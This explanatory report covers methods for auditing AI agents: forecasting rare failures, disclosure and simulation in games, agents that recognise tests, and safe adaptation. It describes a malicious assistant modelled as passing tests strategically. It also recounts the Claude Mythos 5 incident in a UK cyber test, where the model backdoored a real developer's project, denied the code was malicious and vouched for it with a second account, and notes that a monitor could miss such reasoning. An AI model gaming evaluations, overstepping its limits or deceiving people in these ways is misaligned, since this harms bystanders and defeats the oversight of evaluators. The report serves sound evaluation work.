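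For each test input, the auditor measures the probability *p* that the agent fails on it. With grey-box access, the auditor can sometimes calculate this from the model's word probabilities. Otherwise, the auditor has to run the same input many times. An input that fails one time in 10,000 usually looks clean in a single trial, but it is much closer to failure than one that fails one time in a trillion. The method turns *p* into a score,

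ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test,

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative because high scores are rare. One input in *n* scores above the level at which *S* = 1/*n*, so extending the line gives the forecast

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the line gives a failure probability of 1 in a million for the worst input in a hundred and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in a thousand. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and keeps shrinking by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

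| Number of inputs | Failure probability of the worst input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Testing each input once would very probably have produced no failures, but after a million inputs the agent should have encountered one on which it fails about one time in 15.

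Many small probabilities of failure can also add up to a large one. The chance of at least one failure over a set of inputs is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms, where *p* is the probability of failure on each input. For 10,000 inputs that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, this is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

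### Where the line goes wrong

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested inputs, which is true for some probability distributions but not for the bell curve. It also assumes that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. If 1 in 100,000 messages is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 messages will almost certainly contain none of them, and the line will describe only the harmless ones.

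Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts from WildChat labelled "toxic". They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low, in one example by a factor of about 60. An auditor can easily miss this, because the line may fit the tested prompts very well.

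According to one analysis, random noise in the test scores tends to push the forecast up, while a kind of input missing from the tests pushes it down. A bend in the trend line can push it either way. These errors don't reliably cancel, so adding a fixed safety margin to every forecast won't fix the method.

### Training the agent to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the agent rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error.

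The model could reduce the forecast error by becoming more dangerous, because a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if the failures get worse. In an early version of the method, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the model's highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The final method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

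In the main experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attack prompts made up 0.32 percent of the inputs, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually had at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although it made the worst leak just as unlikely.

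The second experiment used a program that has to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but simply training the program to do better at its task reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers corrected the forecasts for systematic errors seen in training. It then reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

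In both experiments, the researchers used artificial inputs designed to make the original forecast fail. On the real WildChat prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how well this works for the models behind today's commercial agents.

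Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first word-piece of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found that the trained model never leaked it, while the original model leaked it 388 times. An auditor should ask for a similar check, using a measure that was not used in training.

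### Which forecasts survive opponents

Deployment simulation and tail extrapolation both rely on future inputs resembling past ones, but opponents choose their inputs after seeing how the agent behaves. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their requests to the model.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor forecasts. Suppose a firm's agent negotiates 100 times a year with each of 1,000 suppliers, at prices between 40 and 90. The auditor forecasts an average price of 65 and two serious failures a year. Then one supplier finds a message that makes the agent fail seriously in every one of their negotiations. This changes 0.1 percent of the negotiations, so the average price can move by at most 0.05. But the firm now has about 100 serious failures a year, 50 times the forecast.

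By the same arithmetic, if a small share *d* of the inputs changes, the failure rate can rise by as much as *d*. That is a small correction to the rate of a common result, but it can be many times the original rate of a rare failure. Forecasts of the worst case are even more sensitive to changes in the inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, however similar the test and deployment inputs are by two standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

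| Who chooses the inputs | Common results, such as the average price | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Can be forecast from recent data | Can be forecast if the test includes the dangerous kinds of input |
| Counterparties who change slowly | Can be forecast if the auditor keeps updating the data | Can be forecast only while no new kind of input appears |
| Opponents who study the agent | Can't be forecast once many of them act on what they learn | Can't be forecast from past inputs |

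The data needs updating more often when the inputs change quickly. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A forecast based on last year's suppliers may therefore be out of date even if nobody has tried to exploit the agent.

Training for forecastability can handle a change in inputs if examples of the new inputs are available. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested the password model with only the mildest attacks and deployed it against the others, the squared error of the original forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same kind of split reduced the error by a factor of 59. A firm usually gets examples of a new attack only after someone has used it, or by searching for weaknesses itself.

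Tail extrapolation is still somewhat useful for estimating what opponents could find with little skill. In the worked example, an opponent who tries 100,000 ordinary messages can expect to find one that works about one time in 60. Sending that message 42 times gives an even chance of success, and sending it 300 times gives over 99 percent. An opponent who searches more cleverly will do better, so these probabilities are a minimum.

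The auditor should therefore report how often opponents succeed for different numbers of attempts, as in a search for weaknesses. OpenAI's tests of Astra against adaptive attackers count the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt. In a separate test based on 1,810 selected attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm with 1,000 suppliers could similarly forecast the share of suppliers who could make the agent fail at least once in their 100 negotiations.

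## Checking what test runs reveal, and to whom

Before an agent meets a real opponent, the auditor places a copy of it in a simulated situation to learn how it behaves. An opponent who obtains a copy can learn the same things. An agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently than it would in real use.

Simulating an agent can reveal only the probabilities of its moves, or also the move it will make. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator. "Mixed-strategy simulation" reveals the robot's probabilities, one third for each move, which don't help anyone beat it. "Pure-strategy simulation" also predicts the random draw, so whoever runs it can win every game. An auditor usually needs only the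 probabilities, and an opponent should never be able to predict the draws.

### What an owner can afford to publish

In a two-player zero-sum game, the owner can publish an equilibrium strategy without losing anything, because its guaranteed value already assumes the opponent plays a best response. An attacker who knows the defence agent guards server X three days in four still causes an average loss of only 0.75 a day.

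If the attacker also knows each day's draw, they can always hit the unguarded server. That is server Y three days in four, for a loss of 1, and server X on the remaining days, for a loss of 3. The average daily loss doubles to 1.5. An agent whose draws leak would do better to stop randomizing and always guard X, which limits the loss to 1 a day.

Most software produces random numbers by calculating a long sequence from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can recalculate the sequence. Auditors like to record seeds so that they can repeat a test run exactly. An opponent who obtained a recorded seed could predict the agent's random choices if the agent still used that seed, so the owner should use fresh, secret seeds after release.

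A trained network that makes no random draws produces the same move whenever it has the same weights and input, apart from occasional rounding differences between machines. An opponent with the weights can try a move on a copy of the agent, see the reply, go back and try another, then use only the best line of play in the real encounter. Choosing at random among several deterministic agents before release doesn't prevent this if the opponent can copy the chosen one, so the random draws have to happen during play.

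In bargaining, disclosure can cost money even if the draws stay secret, as it did for the widget buyer whose seller knew to wait for 80. But it can also help the buyer, because a seller with a cost of 40 does best to accept 45 if convinced that the buyer will offer it once and then leave. Before the owner decides what to publish, the auditor should therefore test a bargaining agent against both counterparts who have read its instructions and counterparts who haven't.

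### Paying to simulate the other side

Sometimes both sides want the agent to be predictable. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues describe a game in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she agrees, the robot can either cooperate, which earns Alice and Bob $20,000 each, or defect and steal her money. Bob earns more if the robot defects, so without further information Alice refuses and both miss a profitable deal.

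Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. Checking every time can't be an equilibrium, because Bob would then always send honest robots, Alice would save the fee by trusting him without checking, and Bob would switch to a defecting robot. At equilibrium, Bob sends a defecting robot 2 percent of the time and Alice simulates 80 percent of the time. Alice then averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

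This no longer works if the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities. Bob can send a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Alice will still lend after checking it. He can lower that to 83.3 percent, where her expected profit from lending reaches zero. When she decides whether to lend, she has already paid the nonrefundable simulation fee, so it doesn't affect her decision. But if Bob always sends the 83.3 percent robot, paying for the simulation loses her $2,000 on average. She therefore stops simulating, and the only equilibrium is again one in which she doesn't lend.

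Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulating probabilities never helps in games where the simulated player can see the other's move before acting. They also prove that it is NP-hard in general to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that benefits both players, so an efficient method for all games is unlikely to exist.

It can help if Alice is able to limit her exposure without the robot noticing. Suppose she can lend under a safer arrangement that halves the profits but limits her loss to $25,000. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below 88.2 percent, she prefers the safer arrangement, which earns Bob less. This gives him a reason to keep the rate at 88.2 percent most of the time.

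| What Alice can do | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the robot's actual move | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Learn only its probabilities | $0 | $0 |
| Learn only its probabilities, with a safer loan available | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Refusing to lend remains an equilibrium in every row, so the players may never reach the better outcomes. Kovařík and colleagues also find benefits in some games that combine trust with coordination. When the simulated player needs some privacy to cooperate, revealing only the probabilities can work better than revealing the move.

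Much of Alice's trouble comes from lowering her standards after she has paid the fee. If she could commit to checking every robot and refusing any that cooperates less than 95 percent of the time, Bob would send one that cooperates 95 percent of the time. Alice would then average $12,000 after the fee, and Bob would average $24,000. An auditor can make this kind of commitment by publishing a pass mark before the tests and refusing to lower it afterwards.

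### Explainable weapons

Armed forces want a weapon to be predictable to their own side but not to the enemy. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon needs to know what it will attack. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. They can hardly do that if nobody can predict what the weapon will do.

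The argument for explainable weapons, which show people the reasons for their choices, starts from these duties. An explanation can help testers discover, for example, that a weapon treats every vehicle moving at night as hostile. It can also help an operator decide when to overrule the weapon and help investigators work out who was responsible for a mistake.

One argument against explainable systems is that an enemy who captures a clear set of rules can exploit it. Requiring reasons that people can follow may also rule out more accurate systems. In missile defence, there may be no time to read an explanation. An explanation may also be wrong, which is worse than having none if it makes the operator trust the weapon too much.

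The worry about capture is weaker than it seems, because an enemy can find an opaque weapon's weaknesses by experiment even when its owner doesn't know about them. Opponents trained against KataGo discovered its trouble with rings of stones, though nobody could read its rules from its network. Wrong explanations are a more serious problem, since a system's stated reasons may have little to do with why it acts.

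Explaining a weapon's rules doesn't have to reveal its next move. Suppose a patrol drone picks one of five approved routes at random each night. The commander can be sure it will stay inside the approved area. But an enemy who has read the code and waits on one route will meet it only one night in five.

The limits themselves are harder to disclose safely. If an enemy knows that a weapon never fires near a hospital, it can place its guns there. The laws of war forbid this, but some fighters will do it anyway. Removing the limit would put patients at risk, and keeping the exact distance secret helps only until the enemy finds it by probing. Disclosure can still help both sides, as when two navies that want to avoid an accidental battle each learn that the other's drones won't fire first.

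### Agents that can recognise a test

The coding assistant that passed 1,000 tests seemed very unlikely to be malicious because the tester assumed that a malicious one would write insecure code on 1 percent of tasks, whatever the circumstances. In their paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues then drop that assumption and let the assistant choose its behaviour with the tests in mind.

An agent can behave differently during tests without consciously planning to. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication but measured it only during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

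In the paper's scenario, the company releases the assistant only if it writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests, and people then use it 10,000 times. A malicious assistant earns 1 for each insecure program it writes after release, *u* for each secure one, and nothing if the company doesn't release it. If it recognises every test, it can pass them all and then write insecure code every time, so passing gives the company no evidence that the assistant is safe.

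If the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, and doesn't remember the tests, it has to choose one probability *p* of writing insecure code in both. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)^1000 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*] × 10,000

The first term is its chance of passing, and the rest is what it gains after release. When *u* = 0, the best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, which gives the assistant a 37 percent chance of passing the tests. If the company started with even odds that the assistant was malicious, a clean result lowers the probability only to 27 percent, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 under the original assumption. But the tests still limit the damage after release to about 10 insecure programs instead of 10,000.

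Running ten times as many tests would reduce the damage to about one program. It would not catch a larger share of malicious assistants, because they would misbehave a tenth as often and still pass 37 percent of the time. The result also depends heavily on the assistant's goals. If a secure program is worth even a thousandth as much to it as an insecure one, it does best by never writing insecure code.

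Partial recognition can change the assistant's best strategy. If the assistant recognises 99 percent of the tests and the other 1 percent look like real use, only about ten tests restrain it, so its best *p* rises to about one in ten. If it recognises no tests, but 1 percent of real uses contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, it does best to write secure code until it sees such a sign. The table gives the results for *u* = 0.

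| What the assistant recognises | Chance that the tests catch it | Insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|
| Every test | 0% | 10,000 |
| Nothing | 63% | about 10 |
| 99% of tests | 63% | about 1,000 |
| 1% of real uses, but no tests | 0% | about 100 |

In the last case, no number of extra tests would catch the assistant. Its best strategy is to pass every test whenever it can recognize more than about 1 in 1,000 real uses as real.

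So a test stays informative about such a system if the system can't recognise either the test or real use, and doesn't remember being tested. The grader must also be able to detect the harm. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant with a third option, writing harmful code that looks secure to the grader, and no number of tests discourages it from doing this.

The paper describes these models as basic illustrations, and their figures shouldn't be used to estimate how often real systems misbehave. The comparison between rows is more useful. An auditor who knows that an agent recognises most of its tests should give those tests little weight as evidence of good behaviour.

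### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In the best-documented incident of confusion between tests and reality, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person during a test and described that person as part of the simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs.

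In the worst of these, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network and searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It settled on two software developers, neither of whom had anything to do with the test, because of a keyword in a project's name and a matching email domain. The agent planned to slip malicious code into one developer's program, expecting a machine in the simulated network to install the update. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying for 34 hours. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

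The set-up made this more likely. Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI had misconfigured the task, leaving it with no apparent solution, and hadn't told the models to avoid tricking people. The testers had thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need that instruction. At first they were unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

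### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined that question for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident with no internet connection. When an agent's history grows too long to fit in its input, the agent continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added 0 to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real.

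The researchers started the model from each edited summary and either let it continue, with another program simulating the responses of websites and tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. Even with all 16 added, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

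An auditor who had only questioned the model would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from correct answers. Given the same kind of summary, five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also predicted harm when asked but frequently attacked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

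Mythos 5 often justified calling the maintainer simulated by citing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human developers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training process and only indirect evidence for the cause.

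They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was confined to this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The two zeros have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment (whether they behave as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from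 better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

Astra's 32 percent is also uncertain because, in 89 percent of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might act differently if it thought the responses were real, though its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic did its own replays and got a similar result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific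 to hacking tests.

Monitoring may not always catch such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the monitor it uses to review records afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that case and three others. In all four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

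### What one incident can show

A single incident in July 2026 disproved any claim that Mythos 5 would never attack an uninvolved person while pursuing a task. It also showed testers a kind of failure to look for in other models, which they then found in wider tests.

It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens. Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 35 percent, and this applies only to that exercise with those settings. The replay figures are higher because the replays start after the agent had already chosen its target and planned an attack. The 60 percent figure comes from simulated exercises that begin with a summary of failed attempts. None of these figures is an estimate for a purchasing agent, or even for Mythos 5 in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

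The Hacker News also cautions against using the counts to compare developers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but most of the 17 belonged to a few connected chains of behaviour, and UK AISI didn't establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, so such a claim is poor evidence that a model would behave well in reality. Evaluators have more reason to discount good behaviour, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual.

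### Practical checks

The test should resemble the agent's real work in the ways the agent can see. The auditor can start from real past inputs, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations, and give the agent the same tools, instructions, time limits and summaries of earlier work that it will have after release. Realistic tests don't need access to real outsiders. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI began building live monitoring and finer controls on network access into its tests after the incident.

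Some tests should have no legitimate solution, so that the right result is for the agent to stop and report failure. For example, the auditor could tell a purchasing agent to buy 500 widgets at 45 each when every seller's cost is 50. The auditor then checks whether the agent invents competing offers, breaks its limits or tries to get round the approval process. Running the same test with and without an explicit rule against these actions shows how much the agent's good behaviour depends on the rule.

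To measure evaluation awareness, the auditor can search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but identified one 45 percent of the time when asked. The question itself may prompt a suspicion that had no effect on the agent's behaviour, and the agent may not write down a suspicion that did affect it. The auditor should report both figures, along with the same measurements on real work for comparison.

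The auditor should also record separately whether the agent thought its surroundings were fake and whether it thought someone was judging its conduct, because the two beliefs can distort the results in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 runs produce no failures, but the agent shows signs of recognising the test in 900 of them. The other 100 then provide most of the evidence about how it behaves when unobserved. By the usual calculation, 100 runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate, compared with 0.3 percent for all 1,000. The 3 percent bound also assumes that the 100 runs are typical of real use and that the agent's reasoning reveals its suspicions.

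The last check is to compare the test results with what the agent does in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, appeared only once Anthropic's own staff were using it under monitoring. A firm can likewise start with a few suppliers and low spending limits, record everything the agent does, and grade that record by the same rules as the tests.

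Suppose the agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure and then fails 30 times in its first 10,000 real negotiations. If the failure rate had been 0.3 percent in the tests too, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000, so something must differ between the tests and real use. The auditor can look for the cause by rerunning the 30 failed cases in the test environment, many times each. If the agent fails there too, the original tests probably lacked the right inputs. If it behaves well, the test environment is changing the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the agent recognises it, and the auditor needs to re-examine the earlier passes.

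## Auditing agents that keep learning after release

Comparing test results with real use helps only while the deployed agent is the same one the auditor tested. Some agents continue training after release. Others have fixed weights but consult a growing record of past interactions, which can change their behaviour just as much.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker agent with fixed weights that reads the record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand against the flawed opponents it had trained with. The same network won 0.54 when the researchers hid the record. Testing such an agent with an empty record therefore doesn't show how it will play after a few hundred hands against an opponent.

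The opponent's moves are also part of that record, so the opponent can influence what the agent learns. Suppose an agent in matching pennies tries to match its opponent by playing whichever side the opponent has shown more often, and heads if the counts are equal. An opponent who knows this shows tails first and wins. Tails now leads, so the agent plays tails, and the opponent shows heads and wins again. The counts are equal again, so the opponent can repeat these two moves and win every round. A supplier could similarly concede quickly on ten small orders, teaching a purchasing agent to wait for concessions. The agent may then run out of time on a large, urgent order.

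An auditor can't test every strategy that an agent might learn after release, but can approve both the rule by which the agent changes and the limits that hold whatever it learns.

### Gain and exposure

An agent that adapts to its opponent is betting that the opponent will keep playing the same way. In matching pennies, an agent that believes its opponent plays heads 70 percent of the time can limit its risk by choosing one side only slightly more often than the other.

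| Agent's chance of heads | Average gain if the belief is right | Average loss against constant tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Playing heads more than half the time raises the agent's average payoff only if the chance of such a switch is below about 29 percent. If the owner will accept an average loss of at most 0.10 a round, the agent can play heads at most 55 percent of the time, however confident it is.

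*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) proves that in matching pennies, an agent that earns some amount per round against a constant player it has predicted correctly must lose at least that much per round when it predicts one wrongly. This holds for any rule the agent follows.

Larger games can offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. One method is the restricted Nash response, as defined in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025). The agent assumes that the opponent follows the agent's model of it with probability *p*, and otherwise plays as well as possible, knowing what the agent assumes. The agent then plays its side of the equilibrium of that game, which is ordinary equilibrium play at *p* = 0 and a best response to the model at *p* = 1. Against one Leduc opponent that called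 too often, a closely related method at *p* = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the possible gain with 6 percent of the exploitability of a full best response.

### Adapting within a budget

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, from July 2026, turns this into a procedure that an auditor could approve. The owner sets a budget, in this case an exploitability of 0.15 chips a hand. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at six points in a session of 800 hands:

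1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation, such as holding a high card and facing a raise.
2. It puts a confidence sequence around each of the 30 frequencies, so that it can check repeatedly without inflating the error rate. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium.
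4. It calculates a restricted response to that model, trying higher values of *p* step by step.
5. It calculates the exact best response against each complete candidate strategy and plays the candidate only if its exploitability is within the budget.

Suppose equilibrium play folds 30 percent of the time in some situation, and the opponent has folded 60 percent of the time in 200 observations. The paper's formula gives an interval of about 16 points either way, from 44 to 76 percent. The whole interval is above the 40 percent threshold, so the agent plans for an opponent who folds 44 percent of the time. If the opponent had folded 55 percent of the time, the agent would have ignored the deviation.

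The paper tested the method against 24 flawed opponents. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of each session.

| How the agent adapts | Gain (chips a hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model, half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, always *p* = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
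| Full best response, once trial hands have proved profitable | 0.034 | not certified |

The budgeted agent collected less than a fifth of what an agent with perfect knowledge would have earned, and did only slightly better than a fixed *p* of 0.5. That fixed setting happened to stay within the budget, but nobody could have relied on it to do so in advance. In a smaller comparison, a fixed *p* of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

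The guarantee holds even if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong. The agent checks the finished strategy against the best possible reply, so a wrong model can reduce its gains but can't push its expected loss above 0.15 chips a hand. One test opponent posed as a weak player and then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to it, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. None of the 36,000 hands in such tests, across three games, exceeded the limit by more than the small tolerance allowed for calculation error.

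The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games small enough to compute an exact best response, and only if the agent plays the checked strategy unchanged. Detecting an opponent's weaknesses requires further assumptions, including that the opponent doesn't change. It can also be slow. Among 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the agent found enough evidence to act against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents who were each giving away at least 1.30 chips a hand, because their mistakes came in a situation that rarely arose.

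### Budgets for a whole session

A limit of 0.15 chips a hand still allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a limit that depends on results. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes their algorithms, which keep a running total of the "gifts" the agent has received through the opponent's mistakes and let it risk no more than that total. An agent that has received gifts worth five chips can risk five and still expect to finish with at least the value of the game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a learning rule can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk.

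An agent can also lose money by gathering evidence. The agent in the last row of the table did so against three opponents because it kept playing trial hands without ever settling the question. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) therefore applies the worst-case limit to every strategy the agent uses, including those meant only to learn about the opponent.

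Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, give the agent a budget for the whole session and never refill it. The budget limits the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities depart from those of a frozen cautious strategy. The agent also compares the opponent's recent play with its long-run play and returns to the cautious strategy if they differ too much. These are the results in Leduc hold'em, relative to the cautious strategy:

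| Session budget | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst test opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | +0.026 | −0.005 |
| Large | +0.075 | −0.020 |
| No limit | +0.104 | −0.092 |

Removing the limit raised the gain by about 40 percent and made the worst loss nearly five times as large. But the last column covers only the opponents tested, and the paper's general guarantee is much weaker. If the session total lies between −*U* and *U*, a budget of *B* limits the expected change to *U*√(2*B*). Over 100 rounds of matching pennies, a budget of 0.5 gives a limit of 100, which is the most anyone can lose anyway. A direct calculation shows that the agent can lose at most about 10 on average, which happens if it plays 55/45 throughout. An auditor should therefore ask for the worst case in money rather than accept a divergence budget as a safety limit.

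### Auditing prices from the seller's records

These budgets protect the agent's owner but not customers, who pay more if pricing agents learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each agent using data it records in use. They count a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market, including the other sellers' prices. Each seller can meet this standard whatever its competitors do, and the auditor doesn't need to see the agent's code.

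Ordinary regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, lets the comparison replace each price with a different one:

*R* = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, *u*ₜ gives the profit each price would have earned in that round, and σ is a replacement rule such as "post 0.60 whenever you posted 0.66".

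In the paper's example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 posts 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177. Its ordinary regret is therefore not positive, so it would pass an audit based on that measure. But it would have earned 0.191 by posting 0.60 whenever it posted 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive, which shows that it was declining to compete.

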